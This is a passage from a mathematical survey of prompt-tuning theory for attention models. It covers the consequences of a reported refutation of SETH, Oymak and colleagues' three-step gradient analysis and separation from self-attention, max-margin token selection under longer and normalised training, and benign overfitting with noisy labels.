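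Both are false. In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any positive constant $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, also formalised in the proof checker Lean.

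Many hardness results have the form "if SETH is true, then this problem has no fast algorithm". In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out that the failure of SETH does not make the conclusions of these results false. The barrier of Hu and colleagues is one such result. The implication they proved still holds, but because SETH is false, it no longer gives any reason to believe that subquadratic attention is impossible for large entries, or that it is possible. Their proof converts a fast attention algorithm into a fast $k$-SAT algorithm but not the reverse, so the new $k$-SAT algorithm does not make attention any faster.

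OpenAI's algorithm does not make $k$-SAT faster in practice either. Szeider (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, 2026) calculated that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store. The claimed refutation does change the standing of the lower bounds.

Finding a hard prompt is still NP-complete, because the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT and assumes neither hypothesis. This rules out a polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP, which is still open. Fortnow stressed that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. The universality theorems and the memory limits do not use SETH either.

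Hu and colleagues advised normalising prompts and weight matrices to keep $B$ small, which they called a necessary condition for subquadratic inference. A small $B$ is no longer necessary, and it is sufficient only where the width condition also holds. Normalising may also make prompts less effective, since the prompts that Wang and colleagues tuned on LLaMA grew in norm as the loss fell.

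## Learning a prompt in three gradient steps: a one-layer attention model

The expressivity results do not show whether gradient descent can find a good prompt, or how many examples it needs. In *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) answered both questions for a single attention layer with one trained prompt vector. They also constructed data on which such a prompt classifies every example correctly, while a self-attention layer with freely trained weights does no better than chance.

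### From a frozen layer to two trained vectors

Place a prompt vector $p$ before $T$ input tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. The fixed-ratio limit concerned input tokens that attend to a prompt. Here the prompt attends to the input, and the classifier reads the layer's output at the prompt's own position. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, the prompt's score on token $t$ is

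$$(W_q\,p)\cdot(W_k\,x_t) = x_t \cdot q, \qquad q = W_k^\top W_q\, p .$$

The softmax turns these scores into weights $a_t$, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A linear head then maps the output to one number, whose sign is the predicted label. The head and the frozen value matrix act one after the other, so a single vector $w$ can stand for both:

$$f(X) = \langle w,\ X^\top \mathrm{softmax}(Xq)\rangle = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\; w\cdot x_t .$$

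Training adjusts $q$, which determines each token's attention weight, and $w$, which determines what the classifier extracts from the weighted tokens. The ratio between two attention weights is $a_s/a_t = \exp((x_s - x_t)\cdot q)$, so training can change it freely by adjusting $q$.

To get this reduction, Oymak and colleagues masked the prompt from the keys, so no input token attends to it and the frozen layer's original output stays the same. The full prediction is then the frozen model's original prediction plus $f(X)$, and they analysed only $f(X)$. They also assumed that $W_q$ and $W_k$ are square and full rank, so for any $q$ there is a prompt $p$ that produces it.

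### Relevant and irrelevant tokens

Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A fraction $\zeta$ of its tokens is relevant, and the rest are not:

$$x_t = \begin{cases} q_\star + y\,w_\star & \text{if token } t \text{ is relevant},\\ -\delta^q q_\star - \delta^w y\,w_\star + z_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The context vector $q_\star$ marks a token as relevant and is the same for both labels. The vector $w_\star$ carries the label through its sign. In Oymak and colleagues' example, each image shows several birds of one species against a background, and the task is to identify which of two species it is. The tokens are image patches, $q_\star$ marks patches that show a bird, and $\pm w_\star$ distinguishes the species. The random numbers $\delta^q \ge 0$ and $\delta^w$ let irrelevant tokens contain misleading traces of both vectors, and $z_t$ is noise.

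| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $T$ | tokens per example |
| $d$ | numbers per token |
| $\zeta$ | share of tokens that are relevant |
| $Q$ | length of the context vector $q_\star$ |
| $W$ | length of the label vector $w_\star$ |
| $\rho$ | cosine of the angle between $q_\star$ and $w_\star$ |
| $n$ | training examples per gradient step |

### Data on which self-attention fails

The self-attention baseline has no prompt. Token $i$ attends to token $j$ with score $x_i^\top M x_j$, and the head multiplies each of the $T$ outputs by the same vector $u$ and sums the results. Training can set $M$ and $u$ to any values, so this baseline includes every model that full fine-tuning of the layer could produce with such a head.

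For the separation theorem, Oymak and colleagues removed the noise and made the irrelevant tokens, with equal probability, either all zero or all equal to $-\Delta r$. Here $r = q_\star + y w_\star$ is the relevant token, and the second case comes from setting $\delta^q$ and $\delta^w$ to the same large number $\Delta$. In both cases each self-attention output is a multiple of $r$, and so is their sum. When the irrelevant tokens are zero, the sum is a positive multiple. When they are $-\Delta r$ and $\Delta$ is large enough, it is a negative multiple, whatever $M$ is. For either label, the head's input therefore points one way in half the examples and the opposite way in the other half, so its accuracy is 50 per cent.

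A prompt avoids this because its query does not depend on the input. Suppose that $q_\star$ and $w_\star$ are perpendicular, and set $q = \Gamma q_\star$ and $w = w_\star$. The prompt's score is $\Gamma Q^2$ on a relevant token and $-\Delta\Gamma Q^2$ on an irrelevant one. Up to a positive factor, label times prediction is

$$y f(X) \;\propto\; \zeta e^{\Gamma Q^2} - \Delta(1-\zeta)\,e^{-\Delta \Gamma Q^2},$$

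which is positive once $\Gamma$ exceeds $\ln(\Delta(1-\zeta)/\zeta)/Q^2$. When the irrelevant tokens are zero, the negative term disappears. The prompt then classifies every example correctly. In self-attention an irrelevant token also issues a query, with its sign flipped, and that query can favour other irrelevant tokens.

Oymak and colleagues also compared the prompt with linear attention, which uses the raw scores without a softmax. Linear attention fails on a different dataset, in which the irrelevant tokens are either zero or $-\Delta(q_\star - y w_\star)$ with $\Delta > \sqrt{\zeta/(1-\zeta)}$.

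| Model | Irrelevant tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-attention | either construction | 100% |
| Self-attention, one head vector for all positions | $0$ or $-\Delta(q_\star + y w_\star)$ | 50% |
| Linear attention | $0$ or $-\Delta(q_\star - y w_\star)$ | at most 75% |

A weaker form of the self-attention result covers a head with a separate vector for each position. In this case, an adversary who knows the trained weights can choose the relevant positions so that accuracy is 50 per cent. A head designed for those positions would make no mistakes.

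The theorem's condition for the self-attention result, $\Delta > (1-\zeta)^{-2}$, is too weak when relevant tokens are rare. With one relevant token $r$ and nine irrelevant tokens equal to $-2r$, the condition holds, since $\Delta = 2$ and $(1-0.1)^{-2} \approx 1.23$. If $M = -cI$ with a large $c$, each token attends to the tokens least like itself. The relevant token then outputs about $-2r$ and the other nine each output about $r$, which adds up to $7r$. The sum is also a positive multiple of $r$ when the irrelevant tokens are zero, so self-attention can classify every example correctly. The error is that the proof bounds one ratio by $1/(1-\zeta)$, although it can come close to $1/\zeta$. For $\zeta \le 1/2$, the stronger condition $\Delta > 1/(\zeta(1-\zeta))$ repairs the argument for a head with one vector. In the example this means $\Delta$ above 11.1, and with $\Delta = 12$ the same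 choice of $M$ gives $-12r + 9r = -3r$. The separation therefore holds, but only for more extreme data than the theorem requires. Oymak and colleagues used $\zeta = 0.4$ in their simulation, where this problem does not arise. Trained self-attention did no better than chance there once $\Delta$ passed about 2.8, as they had predicted.

The data are designed to produce this failure. If $\delta^q$ and $\delta^w$ were fixed, a linear classifier applied to the average token would make no mistakes, except at one particular value of $\delta^w$. The construction needs two kinds of irrelevant token, one of which must be an exact negative copy of the signal. The baseline also lacks the classification token that models such as BERT and vision transformers add, with the same content, to every input. Training $M$ could turn that token's query into $q_\star$, and a head that reads the output at that token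 would then compute almost the same function as the prompt. The prompt's advantage over this baseline is a query that does not change with the input, which some pretrained models already have.

### What each gradient step finds

To study training, Oymak and colleagues set $\delta^q = \delta^w = 0$, so irrelevant tokens are pure noise. They started from $w = 0$ and $q = 0$, used the squared loss $\tfrac12(y - f(X))^2$, and alternated between updating $w$ and $q$. The steps are easiest to follow with unlimited data and $q_\star$ perpendicular to $w_\star$.

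**The first step trains $w$.** With $q = 0$ the prompt attends to all tokens equally, so the gradient only involves the average token. Multiplying a relevant token by the label gives $y q_\star + w_\star$. The $y q_\star$ term averages to zero over the two labels, and the step yields $w_1 = \eta\zeta w_\star$, where $\eta$ is the step size. $w_1$ points in the right direction, but its signal is weak because the noise tokens dilute it.

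**The second step trains $q$.** At $q = 0$ the gradient for one example depends on how each token $x_t$ varies together with its reading $w_1 \cdot x_t$. Relevant tokens have the reading $\eta\zeta y W^2$, and the readings of noise tokens average to zero. Working out the covariance over the tokens of one example and multiplying by $y$ gives approximately

$$\eta\zeta\cdot\zeta(1-\zeta)\,W^2\,(q_\star + y\,w_\star).$$

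Averaging over the labels removes $w_\star$ and leaves a multiple of $q_\star$. The context vector $q_\star$ contains no information about the label, but gradient descent finds it because the tokens whose readings agree with the label also contain $q_\star$. The factor $1-\zeta$ shrinks to zero as all tokens become relevant, because there is then nothing to select.

The expression above is accurate only for small $\eta$. The exact coefficient has an extra factor of $1 + \eta\zeta\sigma^2/T - \eta\zeta^2W^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the first step is too large, $w_1$ overshoots the labels and this factor turns negative, so the second step moves $q$ away from the context vector. If $q_\star$ and $w_\star$ are not perpendicular, $q$ also gains a component along $w_\star$.

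The size $\gamma$ of the second step, by contrast, should be very large. It multiplies all the scores, so if every relevant token scores at least twice as high as the best-scoring noise token, increasing $\gamma$ makes the softmax attention on each noise token approach zero and the attention on each relevant token approach $1/(\zeta T)$.

**The third step trains $w$ again,** now using the tokens that the prompt selects. The attention output is close to $q_\star + y w_\star$, with hardly any noise. The new gradient replaces the old $w$ instead of being added to it. In a finite sample the labels do not balance exactly, so $w$ also gains a small component along $q_\star$, which shifts every prediction by the same amount. A final correction removes this shift by subtracting the average prediction on another sample.

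### How many examples the steps need

The finite-sample theorem applies to noise of about unit size in each coordinate. It requires a context vector that is strong compared with the label vector, with

$$\Big(\tfrac{3}{16} - \tfrac{\rho^2}{8}\Big)Q - \Big(\tfrac94|\rho| + \tfrac1{16}\Big)W \;\ge\; \alpha Q$$

for some constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 3/16. It also requires $\alpha Q$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{\log(nT)}$, a first step $\eta$ of order at most $1/Q^2$, and a sufficiently large $\gamma$. If

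$$n \;\gtrsim\; d\left(\frac{Q}{\zeta W}\right)^{4}\log^5(nd),$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor, then with high probability the trained model's test error is at most

$$2T\exp(-c\,\alpha^2Q^2)$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The proof allows for failure when a noise token scores more than half as high as the relevant tokens, or when its vector is unusually long. The factor $T$ appears because this could happen with any of the noise tokens in an example.

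The fourth power in the condition on $n$ comes from the second gradient step. With $\eta$ of order $1/Q^2$, the useful part of the gradient for $q$ has length of order $\zeta^2W^2/Q$. The proof bounds the sampling noise by a multiple of $Q\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms. The useful part exceeds this bound when $(\zeta W/Q)^2 > \sqrt{d/n}$, and squaring both sides gives the condition on $n$.

Halving the share of relevant tokens therefore multiplies the required $n$ by $2^4 = 16$, leaving logarithms aside. Halving $W$ has the same effect, while doubling $d$ only doubles the required $n$. Doubling $Q$ also multiplies it by 16, but quadruples the exponent in the error bound. A strong context vector makes selection more reliable once the prompt has learned it, but according to this bound it makes the prompt harder to estimate.

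Oymak and colleagues called this sample complexity near-optimal. The linear growth in $d$ fits that description, because $q$ and $w$ together have $2d$ unknown coordinates. But they gave no matching lower bound for the fourth power, which seems too pessimistic given their own argument. Every term in the gradient for $q$ contains $w_1$, so for small $\eta$ the useful part and the noise both shrink in proportion to $\eta$, but their bound on the noise does not.

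The theorem also does not show that a prompt needs fewer examples than full fine-tuning. On the noisy data, Oymak and colleagues compared the prompt with a linear model and did not bound how many examples self-attention would need. The separation theorem does cover self-attention, but it concerns the best possible weights on noise-free data.

### The synthetic test

The linear model is the same head with uniform attention, so comparing it with the prompt shows how much the selection of tokens adds. The average token has a signal of length $\zeta W$ along $\pm w_\star$ and noise of variance $(1-\zeta)/T$ in every direction. The lowest error that a linear model can reach is therefore

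$$\bar\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{\zeta^2W^2T}{1-\zeta}}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$.

Oymak and colleagues simulated examples with 500 tokens of dimension 50, a tenth of them relevant, and set $\sqrt T\,W = 3$. For these values, $\bar\Phi(0.1 \times 3/\sqrt{0.9}) \approx \bar\Phi(0.316) \approx 0.38$, so the linear model gets about 38 per cent of examples wrong even with unlimited data. They trained the prompt on 500 examples with the three gradient steps and averaged over 20 runs. The attention model's error fell towards zero as $Q$ increased to about 3.5.

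For comparison, they derived an exact error formula for the case where the context vector is known and only $w$ has to be learned. It holds in the limit of very many tokens:

$$\bar\Phi\left(\frac{e^{Q^2/4}}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{I}}}\sqrt{\frac{\zeta^2W^2T}{1-\zeta}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{I} = \frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{(1-\zeta)\,e^{-Q^2/2}}{\zeta^2W^2T}.$$

The term $\mathrm I$ measures the error in estimating $w$. In the simulated setting it simplifies to $e^{-Q^2/2}$, and the formula gives the following errors.

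| $Q$ | Prompt with known context, 500 examples | Best possible linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 38% |
| 2 | 21% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 38% |

At $Q = 0$ the context vector doesn't help, and the prompt does slightly worse than the best linear model because it must still estimate $w$ from 500 examples. By $Q = 3$ it makes almost no mistakes.

The formula assumes the best attention strength, $q = (Q/2)\,q_\star/\lVert q_\star\rVert$, which is not especially large. With about 450 noise tokens, the highest noise score along the context direction is typically around 3. If $Q$ is no larger than that, very sharp attention often picks a noise token, and a softer average does better. The three-step theorem relies on very sharp attention, so it needs a larger $Q$. Even with $c = 1$ and $\alpha$ at its upper limit of 3/16, its error bound for 500 tokens drops below 5 per cent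 only when $Q$ exceeds about 17.

The required sample size is just as far from the simulation's. In the simulation, $W$ is only $3/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.13$, while the proof assumes that $W$ is at least of order 1. Ignoring this, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula $d(Q/\zeta W)^4$ gives about 125 billion examples for $Q = 3$, whereas the simulated prompt learned from 500. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not test the predicted dependence on $\zeta$, $Q$ and $W$.

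### Prompts against full fine-tuning on images

Oymak and colleagues also tested prompts on a small vision transformer with 12 layers, width 192 and about 5.4 million weights. They built their tasks from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For pretraining, they repeated each picture four times to fill a larger square, and the model reached 80.43 per cent accuracy. In the first new task, noise covered one to three of the four copies, and the pretrained model's accuracy was 56.35 per cent without further training. In the second, a much bigger change, a single copy appeared at a random position on a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. Accuracy fell to 17.97 per cent.

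They compared three kinds of prompt: one that enters only at the input, one that repeats the same vectors at the input of every layer, and one that has separate vectors for each layer. With 200 vectors per layer, the third kind trains $200 \times 12 \times 192 = 460{,}800$ parameters, about 8.5 per cent as many as full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning was ahead on both tasks when it could use all 50,000 training images. On the ImageNet backgrounds, the best prompt method overtook it when Oymak and colleagues cut the training set to 5,000 images, and again at 1,000. They plotted the accuracies of full fine-tuning without listing the values. They did list results for 100 prompt vectors and for training only the attention weights of the first layer, the case closest to their theory:

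| Method, with trained parameters | 50,000 images | 5,000 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet backgrounds* | | | |
| Prompt at the input (19,200) | 31.89% | 28.06% | 20.52% |
| Same prompt at every layer (19,200) | 38.48% | 36.76% | 33.62% |
| Separate prompt at every layer (230,400) | 47.81% | 42.96% | 36.13% |
| First-layer attention weights (148,224) | 30.35% | 18.53% | 15.46% |
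| *Partly noisy copies* | | | |
| Prompt at the input (19,200) | 68.46% | 67.68% | 64.81% |
| Same prompt at every layer (19,200) | 72.04% | 70.95% | 68.14% |
| Separate prompt at every layer (230,400) | 74.40% | 73.09% | 69.40% |
| First-layer attention weights (148,224) | 73.95% | 70.44% | 65.04% |

Oymak and colleagues attributed the reversal to overfitting, since full fine-tuning trains many more weights and can make less use of pretraining after such a large change in the data. The number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because the separate prompts have more trained parameters than the first layer's attention weights, but their accuracy fell far less with little data. With 1,000 images, training the first layer left the model less accurate on the ImageNet backgrounds than no training at all.

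Accuracy also depends on where the prompt enters the model. With 1,000 images, repeating the same 100 vectors at every layer raised accuracy on the ImageNet backgrounds by 13 points over a prompt at the input, without adding parameters. The theory cannot explain this difference because all three kinds of prompt are identical in a one-layer model.

Oymak and colleagues also plotted the prompts' attention to the patches of one car image. In the first layer, the attention had a tiled pattern like that of the pretraining images. In deeper layers, it began to pick out the location of the small picture. This matches the idea that a prompt selects relevant tokens, although a single image is only an illustration.

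### How far the model reaches

The prompt in this model works by attending to the input, which is not possible in many language models. In models such as LLaMA, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a prompt at the front receives no information from the text that follows. The trained vectors in prefix tuning cannot attend to the input either, because they supply only keys and values, not queries. The analysis fits models in which every token attends to every other, such as BERT and vision transformers.

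A prompt can also change what the input tokens receive, but masking it from the keys removes this effect. Meyer and colleagues studied that effect, so their limit on the outputs a prompt can reach does not contradict the separation theorem. Their classifier reads an input token that attends to the prompt, whereas the classifier here reads the prompt's own position and has a newly trained head.

The analysis folds the frozen value matrix into the head and the frozen query and key matrices into $q$, so the theorem would be the same for a pretrained layer and for one with random full-rank matrices. It doesn't explain how pretraining helps a prompt. In BERT-base, each attention head's keys have 64 dimensions while the tokens have 768, so the vectors $q$ available to one head lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. If most of $q_\star$ lies outside it, no prompt can give that head the attention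 pattern in the proof. Even when every $q$ is reachable, gradient descent on the prompt $p$ follows a different path from gradient descent on $q$, because the frozen matrices rescale each step.

The relevant tokens also contain no noise and are identical within an example, so classification is easy once the prompt selects them. Real image patches of the same bird differ from one another, so a classifier would still have to learn from that variation after the prompt had selected the right patches.

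The training procedure is also simpler than ordinary training. Each of the three steps and the final correction uses its own sample of $n$ examples, for a total of $4n$. The factor of four hardly matters, but the proof requires separate samples so that the noise in each step is independent of the vectors found earlier. Ordinary training reuses its examples many times, and it doesn't set the first step according to the unknown $Q$ and then make the second large enough to saturate the softmax. The theorem shows that three well-chosen steps are enough to find the relevant tokens, but gradient descent that keeps updating the prompt on the same examples requires a different analysis.

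## What longer training does to a prompt vector

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* that a prompt vector grows without limit when gradient descent keeps updating it on the same examples, and they identified the directions it can converge to.

Their classifier has the same form as that of Oymak and colleagues, with a head $v$ and attention weights proportional to $\exp(p\cdot k_t)$, where $p$ is the prompt vector, $k_t = Wx_t$ is the key of token $t$, and $W$ is the key–query matrix. Gradient descent trains only $p$, while $v$ and $W$ stay frozen. Training $W$ with $p$ frozen gives an equivalent path. With matching starting points and step sizes, $W$ always equals, up to scale, the outer product of the frozen prompt and the vector that prompt training would have produced, so it has rank one.

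### The direction with the widest margin

The frozen head determines which tokens are worth selecting. In example $i$ with label $y_i$, the label score of token $t$ is $\gamma_{it} = y_i\, v\cdot x_{it}$, and the loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the token with the highest label score. Pick one token $\alpha_i$ in each example and look for the shortest vector whose attention score on it is ahead of every other token's by at least 1:

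$$p^{mm} = \arg\min_p \lVert p\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot(k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } t \ne \alpha_i .$$

The margin of a unit vector is the smallest lead it gives a selected token over an unselected one, across all examples. The direction of $p^{mm}$ has the largest margin possible for that selection, $1/\lVert p^{mm}\rVert$. The margin matters in the long run because a vector of length $R$ gives each unselected token a weight of about $e^{-R\,\times\,\text{lead}}$. Once $R$ is large, the tokens with the smallest lead account for nearly all the loss that training can still remove. The exponential comes from the softmax, so the result holds for any smooth, strictly decreasing loss.

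As $R$ grows, the direction of the best $p$ of length at most $R$ approaches the max-margin direction for the best tokens. The guarantee for gradient descent is weaker. If all tokens except the best have the same label score within each example, the length of $p$ diverges from any starting point, but Tarzanagh and colleagues proved convergence to that max-margin direction only for a training set with a single example. In general, gradient descent can settle on tokens that are only locally best. A selected token is locally best if it has a higher label score than its neighbours, the tokens whose attention scores under $p^{mm}$ are exactly 1 below its own.

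For instance, suppose an example has tokens A, B and C with keys $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ and label scores 0, 1 and 2, so C is the best token. The shortest vector that selects B is $(1,0)$, which puts B ahead of A by 1 and ahead of C by 1.1. A is B's only neighbour and has a lower label score, so B is locally best. If training starts from $p = (R,0)$, one part of the gradient increases B's lead over A, and another turns $p$ towards C. The second part is weaker by a factor of $e^{-0.1R}$, the ratio of the attention weights on C and A. At $R = 50$ this factor is 0.007, and $p$ keeps growing along $(1,0)$ without ever selecting C. At $R = 10$ it is 0.37, which is large enough for $p$ to turn and select C.

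This is why the local theorem requires a start that is already long and close to the final direction. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement for texts that each contain one token found only with one label, while every other token occurs equally often with both labels. A single large gradient step trains the embeddings together with the vector $p$ of a classification token, and then only $p$ trains. The head is frozen throughout. The length of $p$ diverges, and if its direction converges, the limit is a max-margin direction that selects every predictive token but may also select some uninformative ones. However, the theorem requires a width $d$ above $10^{44}$ even for two texts of two tokens each.

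Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10 and found that the classification token's attention concentrated on fewer image patches as the last layer's key–query matrix grew. This supports the link between growth and sharper attention, but they trained all the weights, so it does not test a prompt in a frozen model.

### Why the last per cent takes so long

Two tokens are enough to show how fast the vector grows. Let the better token have key $k_1$ and label score $\gamma_1$, and the other $k_2$ and $\gamma_2$. The lead is $g = p\cdot(k_1-k_2)$, and the attention on the better token is $\varphi = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

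$$\frac{dg}{dt} = c\,\varphi(1-\varphi), \qquad c = |\ell'|\,(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\lVert k_1-k_2\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss. The slope stays within a fixed range because the output lies between the two label scores, so treat it as constant. When $g$ is large, $\varphi(1-\varphi)$ is close to $e^{-g}$. Then $e^g$ grows at the constant rate $c$, and $g \approx \log(ct)$. Starting from equal attention, the exact solution is $2g + 2\sinh g = ct$.

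| Attention on the better token | Lead $g$ | Training time $ct$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 10,017 |

Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent therefore takes roughly 100 times as long (93 times by the exact formula), although $p$ only doubles in length. Stopping early leaves the training loss only slightly higher, because the loss that further training could remove shrinks like $1/t$.

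*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) also finds logarithmic growth when it analyses gradient descent on the key–query matrix of a minimal attention model with squared loss. The lead grows like $\tfrac12\log t$. The factor of one half fits the derivation above, because if full attention gives zero error, the slope of the squared loss also shrinks like $e^{-g}$, so $dg/dt$ is proportional to $e^{-2g}$. Reaching 99.99 per cent attention then takes about 10,000 times as long as reaching 99 per cent.

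### What normalised steps change

Training slows because the gradient shrinks towards zero. Normalised gradient descent avoids this slowdown by dividing each gradient by its length, which makes every step equally long. In the two-token example, $g$ then rises by the same amount at each step, so reaching 99.99 per cent attention takes only twice as many steps as reaching 99 per cent. In a simulation by Tarzanagh and colleagues, a prompt vector trained this way reached nearly full attention sooner than one trained with a constant step size, whose growth levelled off.

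*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves convergence rates for this method on many examples at once. The paper trains the key–query matrix $W$, freezes the head, and uses the first token of each example as the query. It assumes that tokens from different examples are nearly perpendicular, except for the best tokens of the same class, and that the non-best tokens in an example have equal label scores. If $W$ starts small, in any direction, its length grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$, and the attention outside the best token shrinks exponentially in $t$. The cosine of the angle between $W$ and the max-margin matrix is at least $1 - C/t^{3/4}$ for some constant $C$. This rate follows because each step falls short of perfect alignment by at most about $t^{-3/4}$. These shortfalls add up to at most about $t^{1/4}$,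 which is then divided by the length of $W$, of order $t$.

Vasudeva and colleagues stated the same rate for the distance between the two matrices after scaling both to length 1. That distance is the square root of twice the cosine gap, so their inequality supports only $t^{-3/8}$. The condition on perpendicular tokens also covers the query token, so it rules out a query that is the same in every example, as a prompt's query is. The rate is therefore proved for an attention matrix and does not transfer directly to a prompt vector.

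The proof for training the head together with $W$ requires steps on $W$ that shrink like $1/t$. The length of $W$ then grows only like $\log t$, and the bound on the cosine gap weakens to a small constant plus a term of order $1/\log t$. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) likewise finds that attention concentrates when the scores and values train together, even if more even attention could represent the same predictor.

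In practice the gain from normalising depends on the data. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two text classification tasks, normalised steps were much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent and about as fast as Adam. On image data they were slower than plain steps.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, analysed Muon, which also keeps its steps from shrinking with the gradient. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. They first trained the matrix that maps tokens to predictions, then froze it and trained the key–query matrix. With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the excess loss shrinks like $e^{-C\sqrt t}$, up to a power of $t$, and the margin comes within $O((1+\log t)/\sqrt t)$ of its maximum. Their bound on the margin gap for Adam is weaker,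 $O(1/\log t)$, when the step size decays more slowly than $1/t$. Adam adds a small constant to the quantity it divides by, so its updates shrink with the gradients once these fall well below that constant.

Muon and Adam also approach different limits, because each maximises the margin relative to a different measure of the matrix's size. Muon's measure is the largest singular value, and Adam's is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

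The same paper gives a guarantee for new contexts. For a fixed query, the difference between two tokens' attention scores does not depend on the other tokens present. If training makes token $u$ score higher than $v$ in one context and $v$ score higher than $w$ in another, then $u$ scores higher than $w$ in a context that contains both, even if no training context did. The proof assumes exactly perpendicular embeddings and training data in which every context contains the token that predicts the right answer.

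### When some of the labels are wrong

A max-margin direction fits the training set, which may not be good when some labels are wrong. Flipping a label reverses the sign of every label score in that example, so the best token to select is then the one that most resembles the wrong class. In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Sakamoto and Sato (2024) studied when a model can fit such labels and still classify new data correctly, which is called benign overfitting. They trained the prompt vector $p$ and the key–query matrix $W$ together and froze a pretrained head that already roughly separates the two classes.

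In this data model, one token in each example is a class vector $\mu$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. A few weak tokens contain a much smaller copy of a class vector, and one of them points to the wrong class. The other tokens are pure noise. A small share of the training labels is flipped. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR} = \lVert\mu\rVert/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, and the outcome depends mainly on $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ for $n$ training examples. This is the ratio of $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ to $\sigma^2 d$. The numerator is the squared length of a class vector times $n$, because all $n$ examples help to learn the class vectors. The denominator is roughly the squared length of the noise in one example, which helps to fit only that example.

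- When $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large, attention goes to the class token in every example. The model gets the flipped examples "wrong" in training and makes few errors on new data.
- When it is small, the model memorises the noise. In a flipped example, attention first leaves the class token and then moves to the confusing weak token, so the model fits the wrong label. It can still do well on new data, because their noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise it memorised.
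- When $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is far below $d^{-1/2}$, chance overlaps between noise vectors outweigh the class signal, and overfitting is harmful.

In the benign case, good test accuracy may arrive very late. The lead within a memorised example grows like the logarithm of training time, as in the two-token calculation. The attention score on the class vector, which is needed to classify new examples, is only guaranteed to grow $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times as fast. At that rate, if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 0.1$, raising the score by 1 multiplies the training time by about $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$. Sakamoto and Sato compared this with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises much later. Their theorem guarantees low test error by the late time, but it does not prove that test error is high until then, because the lemma behind it gives only a lower bound on the class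 score.

The benign case also requires very high-dimensional tokens. The theorem assumes that $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of order $d^{-1/4}$ and that $n$ is at least of order $\log d$, while benign overfitting needs $n$ well below $1/\mathrm{SNR}^2$. So $n$ must lie between $\log d$ and $d^{1/4}$. If every unspecified constant is 1, this is possible only when $d$ exceeds about 5,500, roughly seven times the width of BERT-base.

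Their simulations used 20 training examples with a fifth of the labels flipped. They trained the attention model with its frozen head and, separately, a complete one-layer transformer encoder:

| Width and signal length | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Attention only: training / test accuracy | Whole encoder: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=5{,}000$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=5$ | 0.1 | 100% / 87% | 100% / 49% |
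| $d=2{,}000$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=20$ | 4 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| $d=1{,}000$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=100$ | 200 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Partial training clearly does better in the first row, but it had an advantage because its frozen head was built from the true class vectors, while the encoder had to learn them from 20 noisy examples. In the benign run of the middle row, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 4, so the predicted delay is negligible ($e^{1/4}\approx 1.3$). The table therefore confirms the three outcomes but does not test the predicted late rise in test accuracy.

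On real data, Sakamoto and Sato took pretrained vision and text models, trained the classification head on clean labels and froze it. They then reinitialised the last layer's attention weights and trained only those for 2,000 epochs, with a tenth of the labels flipped. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, test accuracy was 95.1 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent with clean labels. The training loss stayed above zero, so the model had not fully fitted the wrong labels. On the news classification task AG-news, the model did fit them, and accuracy was 77.6 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent with clean labels. With only 20 noisy examples, it was 83.6 per cent. If the signal-to-noise ratio were fixed, more data should have made overfitting less harmful, so the simple data model does not fully describe this task.

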